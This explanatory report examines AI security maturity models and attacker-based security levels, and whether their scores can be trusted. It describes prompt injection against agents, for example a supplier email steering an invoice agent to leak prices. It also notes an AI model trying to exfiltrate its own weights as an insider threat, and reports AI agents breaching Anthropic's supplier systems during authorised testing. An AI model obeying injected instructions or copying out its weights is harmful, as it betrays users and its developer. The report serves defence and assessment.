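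The Utilize pillar can affect a company's maturity stage more than its 30% weight suggests. Suppose a company scores 5 for Protect and 5 for Govern. It uses no AI to detect threats, respond to alerts or search for hidden threats, so it gives itself 0 for each. It scores 3 for skills and 3 for vendor checks, so its Utilize score is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. Its weighted score is 3.86, but the Minimum Pillar Rule limits it to stage 2, the same stage as an organisation that scores 2 on every question.

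The descriptions for 0 and 1 are the same, so the company could have chosen 1 instead of 0 for the three uses of AI with no change in its practices. Its Utilize score would then be 1.8, and it could reach stage 3 if SANS rounds pillar scores to the nearest whole number before applying the rule.

SANS argues that weakness in Protect or Govern is more serious than weakness in Utilize, and it weights the pillars accordingly. The Minimum Pillar Rule contradicts this by treating a low score in any pillar as equally serious. Utilize is useful for grading a security team, but it doesn't belong in a grade of how well an organisation defends its AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves the use of AI in security work out of its model. A buyer who wants to know about defence can ask for the Protect and Govern scores separately, or take their simple average, since their default weights are equal.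 That average is 2.9 for the retailer and 5 for the company that uses no AI in its security work.

### OWASP's grid for agents

OWASP takes a different approach to agents. It compares how an organisation governs each agent with the kind of agent it is, and the result is a list of mismatches instead of one score. The grid, called the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, appears in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six types of deployment:

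| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AT0: shadow AI | Staff use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1: vendor-embedded assistant | The supplier controls the assistant entirely |
| AT2: platform-integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3: citizen-developer agent | An employee sets up an agent without writing code, and it acts on real data |
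| AT4: code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with access to a computer or cloud account |
| AT5: custom in-house agent | The organisation built the agent and controls its identity, tools and limits |

The magazine also lists four levels of governance:

- **Level 0:** the organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring particular risks, and keeps few logs.
- **Level 1:** teams run pilot projects without defined limits on what agents may decide, and responsibility is unclear.
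- **Level 2:** formal policies, a named owner and human approval of high-impact decisions are in place, but monitoring is only periodic.
- **Level 3:** staff monitor agents continuously and can stop them at once, and software enforces the policies.

Sources differ on the grid's size. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* also describes types AT0 to AT5 and levels 0 to 3, but VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* includes a level 4, at which an organisation continuously adapts its controls to new agents, threats and regulations. Infosecurity Magazine's lists stop earlier, but it indirectly supports a larger grid by describing one axis as reaching "adaptive automated enforcement" and the other as reaching multi-agent and federated systems. The full grid is therefore probably larger than six by four. This doesn't affect the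 examples below, which use only types and levels from the magazine's lists.

A cell in the grid is green if governance matches the deployment, yellow if the security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does, and red if governance is too weak. Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leaders, told an audience in June, "Don't operate in the red cells." An organisation can leave a red cell by investing in controls designed for agents, or by cutting the agent's permissions and independence until existing controls are enough.

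Fogel adds that strengthening traditional controls isn't enough, because agents work at machine speed and monitoring has to keep up. The report's controls include live baselines of behaviour, ways to stop an agent immediately and short-lived credentials. John Sotiropoulos, a board member of the OWASP project, recommends starting with the most advanced agents in use and the riskiest work they do.

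### Three agents on the grid

Suppose the retailer places three of its agents on the grid. The assistant is shown as it was before it leaked customer records, when the mail server could raise an alert but could not suspend the assistant. The decisions are based on the descriptions of the types and levels, not on OWASP's own colours.

| Agent | Type | Governance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service assistant | AT5 | Level 2: it has an owner, written limits and human approval above £50, but staff review most of its activity only periodically | Raise governance |
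| Invoice agent, which the finance team built without code to read suppliers' emails, update orders and reply | AT3 | Level 1: nobody has defined what it may decide | Cut permissions |
| Coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's laptop with keys to the live shop | AT4 | Level 1: the developer approves commands from a list of permitted ones | Cut permissions now, and raise governance before restoring any |

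Refunds are a large part of the assistant's purpose, and taking away its refund tool would remove much of its value. The retailer therefore has good reason to pay for continuous monitoring and an automatic stop, especially as the cost is spread over the 2,000 emails the assistant handles each day.

The invoice agent handles perhaps 20 emails a day, too few to justify the same expense. The retailer can use Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" to decide which of the agent's abilities to remove. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that, unless a person approves its actions, an agent may do at most two of three things, which are seeing private data, reading text that outsiders could have written, and sending information out. The invoice agent does all three, so an injected instruction in a supplier's email could make it send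 confidential prices to a stranger. If it can only draft replies and order changes for an employee to check, it can no longer send information out by itself, and the finance team still saves most of the typing.

The customer service assistant breaks the same rule because it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' records and sends replies. Restricting its replies to the verified customer and approved couriers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Applied strictly, the rule would require an employee to approve every reply, and the retailer would have to decide whether the assistant was still worth running.

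The coding agent is the most urgent case because a single command could damage the live shop. Its list of permitted commands also gives less protection than it appears to. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment, so that ordinary commands, approved automatically because they were on the permitted list, delivered malicious code. The retailer should remove the agent's keys to the live shop immediately and run the agent in a sandbox. It can consider restoring some access once it has set limits, named an owner and arranged monitoring.

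Cutting permissions doesn't always move an agent to another column. A coding agent that can't run code stops being AT4, but the customer service assistant would remain AT5 even if it could only answer questions about opening hours, because the retailer built it. The types depend on both who made an agent and what it can do, so a harmless in-house agent can rank above a supplier's assistant that reads every employee's email. The retailer has to judge for itself when the remaining permissions are limited enough for its controls.

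The grid also has no equivalent of the SANS evidence cap. Saleme points out that an organisation that places itself at level 3 on its own word can end up in the same cell as one that does so after independent attacks with published results. Saleme proposes a third axis for the type of evidence, with a limit on what each type can support. For example, a test showing that a payment service refuses a suspicious request on arrival doesn't show that the service enforces a spending limit when money moves. This is stricter than the SANS cap, under which the test report would count as a document for either claim. The retailer could add the axis to the grid as one extra column, recording the evidence for each agent's governance level and who checked it.

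## Whether maturity scores can be trusted

A customer has two reasons to question the retailer's maturity score. Another assessor might have given a different score, so the score may not be repeatable. It may also fail to predict breaches, because organisations with higher scores might suffer just as many as those with lower scores.

A repeatable score can still be useless. If assessors graded organisations by the number of pages in their AI policies, they would always agree, and the grades would measure almost nothing about security. But poor repeatability limits predictive value, because errors in the scores weaken any observed correlation with breaches. Suppose the true correlation between maturity and breaches is −0.5, but only half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between organisations. The observed correlation would then be −0.5 × √0.5, or about −0.35.

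### Grading the same agent twice

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an unusually detailed test of repeatability. Its maturity model grades one released version of an agent, not the organisation that built or uses it, so the results are only indirect evidence about the SANS and Cloud Security Alliance models. But the paper found no maturity or governance model for agents for which anyone had reported how well assessors agreed on the levels.

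AgentStripes covers 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long an agent can run and keeping passwords out of its code. Each gets a rating from 0 to 3, which is divided by 3 and multiplied by a credit for the strength of the evidence. The credit is 0.5 for documentation, usually 0.7 for code, and 1 for a test in the assessor's own sandbox. If an assessor rates an approval step 2 after reading the code, it contributes 2/3 × 0.7, or about 0.47 out of 1. The model averages these contributions, giving more weight to capabilities whose absence could do more harm, and converts the result to a score out of 100. Every 12.5 points earn one "stripe", up to seven.

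Minimum requirements then limit the result. An agent gets at most one stripe if any of its main safeguards is inadequate, and at most two until somebody has shown in actual runs that the safeguards work. This is stricter than the SANS evidence cap, which a document can satisfy.

The researchers applied the model to the public repositories of 30 agents, which contain the agents' code and documentation. They didn't use evidence from running the agents, so no agent could earn more than two stripes. Three language models judged every capability, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a level. Of the 30 agents, 17 received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 remained undecided because the judges had not seen the files they needed. Those files existed, but each judge received at most 90,000 characters per agent, which software selected largely by file name.

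The researchers then had new panels judge the agents again:

| What changed | Agents with the same level | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| The judges and, for most agents, the evidence they saw | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With so few levels in use, two panels that assigned levels at random, each in its usual proportions, would have agreed on about 45% of the 22 agents, so the actual 50% is hardly better than chance. The first comparison is also slightly imperfect because the original judges could have opened files outside their selection, while the new ones could not.

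Ratings of individual capabilities were much more consistent than levels. Even when the evidence changed, the two panels gave the same rating to 84% of the capabilities they had both rated. They disagreed mainly about which capabilities they could rate, and one missing rating could change an agent's level.

Two assessors who judge evidence in the same way may still give an organisation different scores if they request different documents or interview different people. For example, one might ask the retailer for its refund policy while the other asks for the payment service's settings. Only the second would learn that software enforces the £50 limit. A fixed list of evidence to examine would probably improve repeatability more than more detailed descriptions of each level.

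The judges agreed least on two important safeguards: whether an agent separates outside text from its instructions (0.37 on a scale similar to kappa) and whether it reports failures (0.22). The researchers treat agreement below 0.667 as experimental. Separating outside text from instructions helps protect against prompt injection, so buyers should be especially careful with grades for that safeguard.

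Naik and colleagues also randomly varied the weights, evidence credits and other scoring settings 2,000 times, and the level changed for at most one agent each time. But lowering the minimum rating for the main safeguards by one point changed 13 of the 30 levels. The researchers chose this minimum by judgement, as SANS apparently did with its caps.

The test has several weaknesses. All the judges came from one family of language models, no people rated the agents for comparison, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results. Human assessors may be more consistent than the models, or less so. Their task is harder because an organisation's staff may describe their work differently to each assessor, whereas a repository stays the same between assessments.

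### Self-assessment, consultants and certifiers

An organisation that assesses itself knows more about its systems than an outside assessor can learn in a week, and it can repeat the assessment cheaply. But it also benefits from a good result, and its staff may overlook problems they have grown used to. For years, the US Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements about their security. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that many had not consistently put the required controls in place.

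Consultants can compare an organisation with their other clients and ask questions that its own staff would not think of. But a consultant who also sells improvements benefits from a low score before the work and a higher one after it. The retailer can reduce this conflict by hiring one firm to assess its security and another to improve it.

Certifiers work under stricter rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits a certifier from auditing a system on which it has recently advised. But the audited organisation is still the certifier's customer and can choose another certifier next time.

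An experiment outside security suggests how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

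The quality of a permissions review is harder to measure than pollution, so a lenient security auditor would be harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor. The experiment gives customers a reason to ask who chose the auditor and whether anybody rechecks the work, though it doesn't show that security auditors are lenient. For a large contract, the customer could choose and pay the assessor directly.

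### What certificates and registries cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI. The auditor reads the documents, then checks through interviews and samples of records that people follow them. The retailer would have to review the standard's 38 reference controls and justify leaving any out. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifiers, including their knowledge of AI.

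The auditor doesn't attack the AI system, so a malicious email may still manipulate a certified retailer's assistant. The organisation also chooses the certificate's scope, which could include its product recommendations but leave out its refund assistant. Customers should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

A certificate can also outlast the system that the auditor examined. Naik and colleagues treat an AgentStripes result as valid only for the version assessed, so it lapses with every new release. That rule would be impractical for an ISO certificate, which covers how an organisation manages change. The retailer's customers would therefore need both the certificate and recent test results for the current version of the assistant.

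The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR, a public registry where suppliers publish security assessments, and added a programme for AI in October 2025. At the first level, a supplier assesses itself by answering the questionnaire that accompanies the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, then publishes the answers. The alliance offers automated scoring, which may catch vague or incomplete answers but cannot inspect the supplier's systems. The next level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

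Publishing answers in the registry has some value even without an audit, because the supplier commits to specific statements that a customer can compare with other suppliers' answers or write into a contract. If the supplier of the retailer's language model says it logs every access to customers' prompts, the retailer can ask to see a sample log. But the registry entry doesn't prove that anyone has already looked at one.

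### The framework in the US defence act

Another outside requirement comes from the US defence act for 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then make its contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a contract with the department, and it protects model weights and training data as well as finished systems.

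The strictest requirements will apply to the most capable AI systems and must give protection similar to that of national security systems. This resembles grading a defence by the attacker it should withstand. Congress also wants metrics for "measuring progress and effectiveness". Depending on how the department defines effectiveness, these could produce better evidence than most maturity models have.

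The act requires a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A related review of how the department secures its AI was due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

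Congress wants the department, where feasible, to build the framework onto its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is under review. Despite its name, CMMC has not graded process maturity since the department removed that part in a 2021 revision. Its Level 2 now follows NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). A phase due to start on 10 November 2026 would have made outside assessments mandatory for many contractors (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). On 13 July the department, now also known as the Department of War (2026), suspended that phase, citing costs and barriers for smaller companies.

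A procurement memo from the Department of War (2026) still lets buyers ask for self-assessments and keeps SP 800-171 as the baseline. A contractor that knowingly reports a false score risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, so these self-assessments are more credible than a voluntary questionnaire. The government also plans to conduct some evaluations itself during the pause.

A shortage of assessors had made the outside checks difficult anyway. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme had about 100 assessors but needed thousands. The department had earlier estimated that nearly 80,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment at Level 2. If each company were assessed every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 267 assessments a year, more than one every working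 day.

The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support mostly reflects the opinion of contractors, who would have paid for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a programme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. Arrington, who previously held that office, argues against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short-term and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An AI framework with outside assessments would face the same shortage, and its assessors would also need to understand AI.

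### Process maturity and software defects

The best evidence that maturity levels predict results comes from ordinary software. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large IT company. Products developed at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model had fewer defects. The more mature processes took extra effort, but they saved more effort than that by reducing rework.

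In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter examined 7,545 defects from a major software company. Defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels of process improvement, which suggests that better processes don't remove only trivial errors. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were unclear, as they often are for AI systems. The retailer, for example, can state exactly how to calculate a refund, but it can't list every wording that should make its assistant suspicious.

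These studies make it plausible that maturity helps with security, since many breaches begin with a software defect. But each examined a single company, and other companies may take their processes less seriously. The findings about defects also may not fully apply to attacks, because attackers search for defects they can exploit, whereas users run into them by chance.

Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If a better process halves the number of flaws to ten, that chance is still about 89%, so the risk from this attacker falls by only about a tenth.

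### Controls and incidents

Research on security itself deals more with particular controls than with maturity levels. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies that compared security measures with incidents. The most effective measure was reducing the number of systems attackers can reach from the internet, followed by installing security updates quickly. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, protected individual accounts well. Its benefit across whole organisations was less clear because many had introduced it inconsistently.

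Woods and Seymour concluded that results depend more on how an organisation implements a control than on whether it has the control. A yes-or-no questionnaire, such as the one in OWASP's light assessment, can miss differences in implementation.

Insurers can link such answers to losses, because many ask about security before they sell a policy and later receive the claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their cyber incidents. Organisations that used software to apply secure settings automatically were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication made a clear difference only when it covered all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data. Even then, organisations without it were about 1.4 times as likely to suffer a successful attack.

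Coalition, a US cyber insurer that employs Woods and Seymour, can also see parts of its customers' networks from outside. It reported that in 2023 businesses with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as other customers. An insurer can check for such a device in seconds, but a maturity questionnaire might not cover it.

The UK government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme requires five groups of technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates, and doesn't grade process maturity. The figure is encouraging, but companies that apply for a certificate may already have been more careful than others.

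All these comparisons have a similar difficulty, because nobody assigns security practices to companies at random. The difference can even hide a real benefit. In this invented example, banks attract more attacks than small shops and are also more mature:

| | Higher maturity | Lower maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 banks | 16 breaches among 80 (20%) | 6 breaches among 20 (30%) |
| 100 small shops | 1 breach among 20 (5%) | 8 breaches among 80 (10%) |
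| All 200 | 17 breaches among 100 (17%) | 14 breaches among 100 (14%) |

Mature organisations do better within each group but appear slightly worse overall, because most of them are banks, which have worse results as a group. Better monitoring also makes mature organisations look worse, because they find breaches that others miss. Insurance claims data partly avoids this problem, since large losses are hard to overlook, but it leaves out uninsured organisations and losses too small to claim. Almost all of it concerns conventional attacks, so insurers can't yet show which AI-specific controls reduce losses.

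### What supports the AI maturity models

No AI security maturity model has comparable evidence that organisations at higher levels suffer fewer attacks or losses. Some have only a simulation or the opinion of experts behind them:

| Model | What its developers have done to test it |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model | A simulation |
| AI-ZTMM, which grades an organisation's control over its agents | Expert review, and a comparison with attack cases in MITRE ATLAS |
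| Cloud Security Alliance | Expert drafting and review, and public comments on the general structure |
| SANS | Expert review and field assessments with practitioners |
| CMMI AIM | Three pilot appraisals |
| Accenture and Software Engineering Institute | Interviews, a survey and pilots with companies |
| AgentStripes | A test of repeatability on 30 agents |

The descriptions of the first two models come from Naik and colleagues, who add that no organisation had yet applied AI-ZTMM. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports that in the simulation for the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, higher levels went with fewer risk incidents and fewer uncontrolled agents. A simulation can show what would happen if its assumptions about agents and controls were true. If the programmer assumes that approval rules stop most harmful actions, simulated companies with those rules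 will have fewer incidents, but evidence for the assumption has to come from real organisations.

Telukunta and colleagues criticise existing maturity models for agents because these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. Their own five-level model gives the greatest weight to an organisation's weakest area. They scored 35 publicly documented deployments, and all fell into the lowest band. That may accurately reflect current practice, although public documents seldom describe every safeguard. The result also means the scale can't yet separate safer deployments from more dangerous ones.

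Testing whether organisations at higher maturity levels have fewer incidents would take a large study. Suppose that 10% of organisations at level 2 have a serious AI incident each year, compared with 5% at level 4. Researchers would need about 435 organisations at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in one year, at the usual significance threshold. They would also need to persuade all 870 to report their incidents honestly, and to account for differences in size and industry.

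Authorised attacks would give answers sooner than waiting for real breaches. Naik and colleagues propose testing whether agents that fail their model's safety requirements commit more violations under attack than agents with similar scores that pass. They would regard a difference of at least ten percentage points as meaningful. Researchers could test organisations similarly by sending the same 400 malicious emails to test copies of assistants at companies with different maturity levels, although this would measure only one part of security.

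### Siponen on existence and quality

The main theoretical objection to such models comes from Siponen (2006), *Information security standards focus on the existence of process, not its content*, which argued that security standards require certain activities but give little guidance on how well organisations should carry them out. For example, the retailer could satisfy a requirement for staff training with a ten-minute video that everyone skips through. The auditor would find a programme, a schedule and full attendance records, but a forged email might still fool the staff.

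The criticism covered the Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model, a direct forerunner of today's AI security scales. Siponen and Willison extended the criticism in *Information security management standards* (2009), objecting that such standards are too general for organisations with different needs and are justified by appeals to common practice and authority. Most of the AI maturity models are open to the same objection, since their levels depend mainly on expert opinion.

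Defenders of process standards reply that the generality is deliberate. A standard that prescribed one method of training would suit some organisations badly and soon go out of date. A documented process is also easier to inspect and improve than a different approach from every employee. The retailer, for example, can only find out whether its permission reviews work if it holds them regularly.

Another reply is that higher maturity levels do cover quality, because organisations have to measure their results and act on them. This is a good answer when they measure the right thing. The retailer could count how many permissions reviews its teams completed on time, or it could plant ten unnecessary permissions and count how many the reviewers find. Either measurement might satisfy the same maturity level, but only the second would show whether the review works.

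Siponen's objection is therefore strongest against the lower maturity levels and against assessments that accept any document as evidence. Woods and Seymour's finding about implementation also supports it. The objection doesn't show that processes are useless, and an assessor can answer much of it by asking for the result of a process as well as proof that it took place.

### Bach's critique of the Capability Maturity Model

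In *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994), software testing specialist James Bach criticised the CMM, the model from which these scales descend. Bach argued that it had no formal theory and only vague evidence behind it, and relied on the experience of knowledgeable people whose opinions other experts might reasonably dispute. Bach also objected that it focused on processes and gave too little weight to the people doing the work, and pointed to successful software companies that would have been rated at the lowest level. Most seriously, Bach warned that organisations might pursue a higher level instead of better software.

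The model's developers, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, had already conceded part of this in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1* (1993), where they wrote that it was no "silver bullet" and did not cover how to hire, motivate and keep competent people. In 1995 the Software Engineering Institute published a separate People Capability Maturity Model to fill that gap. The AI models from SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance include staff training or skills, but a grade for training is a poor measure of whether a company's only expert on AI agents is competent.

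The evidence has also improved since 1994. *Software Quality and the Capability Maturity Model* (1997), by Herbsleb and colleagues from the institute, describes a survey in which people from more mature organisations generally reported better quality and productivity. This was weak support, because respondents may have known their organisation's level and the institute was defending its own model. Harter and colleagues' later count of defects was much stronger evidence. Bach's successful companies show that organisations with a low level can do good work, but they can't show that maturity is useless, because disorganised companies that failed are easier to overlook.

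Bach's warning about pursuing levels has held up best. How much it applies depends on how an organisation uses its score. A security team that grades itself privately to plan next year's work gains nothing by exaggerating. Once a contract or an insurance discount depends on reaching level 3, the easiest way to get there may be to write the missing documents. Defenders of certification answer that many companies would do nothing without such pressure, and that even reluctant improvements can help. A buyer who sets a minimum level can keep some of that benefit by also requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as an attack test of the current version of the system by a tester the buyer chooses.

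## Grading security by the attacker it can stop

An attacker-based security level grades a defence by the strongest attacker it should withstand, not by how established an organisation's practices are. Developers of the most capable AI models are the main users of these levels, because their models' weights are worth stealing. The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had such weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

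### Five levels and five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines the attacker's money, skills, staff and existing access. Each security level (SL) should stop the class of attacker with the same number:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Up to $1,000 |
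| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Capable hackers who make a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations (OC5) | A rare operation that a leading state designs for one target | Up to $1 billion |

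To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The experts helped to score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A safeguard against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. For example, if breaking into protected hardware scored 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, protection against it would first appear at SL4. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs every safeguard from SL1 to SL3.

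The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the two highest levels rest on the most disputed judgements. Public records can't resolve these disagreements. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, not poisoned training data or most prompt injection. A developer could therefore reach SL4 even if a malicious email could still fool assistants built on its model.

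### An employee copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to sell a copy of a model whose weights take up two terabytes.

**At SL1,** the company controls who can open the weights, keeps a log and encrypts the files as best it can. An engineer who needs the weights for work can still copy them to a laptop and take it home, though the company might identify the engineer from the log afterwards. Lisa Thiergart, who directs a task force on SL5, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

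**At SL2,** the weights stay on servers, a separate system manages the encryption keys, and the company monitors copies across its network. The theft is now easier to notice, but the engineer can still read the file. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at this level and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks.

**At SL3,** the engineer can no longer open the file. Staff work with the model through a software interface designed to make the weights hard to copy. Few people have access to the interface, and sensitive actions need a second person's approval. Software looks for unusual behaviour, and there are two independent layers of security in case one fails. To steal the weights, the engineer would need an accomplice or flaws in both layers.

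**At SL4,** an intelligence agency may be helping the engineer and may know of flaws that nobody else has found. The company isolates the storage, bans personal devices near it and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes over an ordinary connection of ten gigabits per second, but 185 days with a hardware limit of one megabit per second. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 46 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit must still let the model's answers reach users, so a busy service needs a higher limit and gets less protection.

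**At SL5,** a state may have spent years getting the engineer hired and may also have tampered with the company's equipment. One safeguard is to use AI chips that run only authorised code. But the engineer could still combine several permitted operations to move data out, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

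### Work on the highest level

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into a list of controls. It appeared in March, with an update on 4 June, and contains 43 controls in ten families. Like NIST's overlays for AI, it adapts NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start work on them years in advance. The standard also treats an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as a kind of insider.

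The group behind the standard is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI developers, according to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it also plans to propose joint research with US government agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach the level, partly because AI will strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own.

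RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach from weights to a developer's research ideas. It identifies 44 ways to steal these ideas and proposes five matching levels of protection. Ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can pick some up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### What developers promise, and who checks

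Developers set their own targets in safety frameworks, which link stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. They revise these texts often, so every comparison needs dates. The three leading US developers had made these commitments by the end of 2025:

| Developer and text | Commitment on protecting weights |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Recommends RAND levels by capability: roughly SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it |
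| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | Its ASL-3 standard should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but excludes states that specifically target the company and sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Requires stronger security controls for models with "High" capability, including regular audits by third parties, but names no RAND level |

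Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its entry describes the earlier standard, as it stood when the company first applied it, to Claude Opus 4. Anyone relying on these commitments should check for a newer version.

The texts are hard to compare because only Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly. Anthropic's standard covered similar outside attackers to SL3, but SL3 is also meant to stop insiders. SL3 could therefore include an engineer who already worked on systems that handle the weights and whom Anthropic's standard did not cover.

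A developer's system card, the report it publishes with a new model, normally names the safeguards that apply. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, placed the model under ASL-3. Readers can learn what the developer decided from such a card, but they cannot verify that the engineer in the example would fail. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of the defences would help attackers. RAND accepts this but warns that one security team's unusual view of the threats could affect many people outside the company.

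Outsiders have to estimate developers' actual security level, which Thiergart says in *Security* is "of course not publicly stated anywhere". The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts it at roughly SL3, which would leave developers exposed to attacks by well-resourced states. Neither this estimate nor a developer's own statement can replace an independent assessment of a named system, with a published scope and date.

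### How outside researchers entered Anthropic's systems

On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of DOGE, a US government cost-cutting office, had founded the company a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents exploited third-party software used for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral has not named the suppliers. By its account, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The researchers were working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

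Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest version of the company's reply. Anthropic said the researchers saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools. If so, the 12 hours in the article's title cover only the part of the attack that worked.

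The two companies disagree about what the test means. Cathedral's draft report, quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), calls the findings a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed only the absolute minimum of data. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust.

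Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but added that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone.

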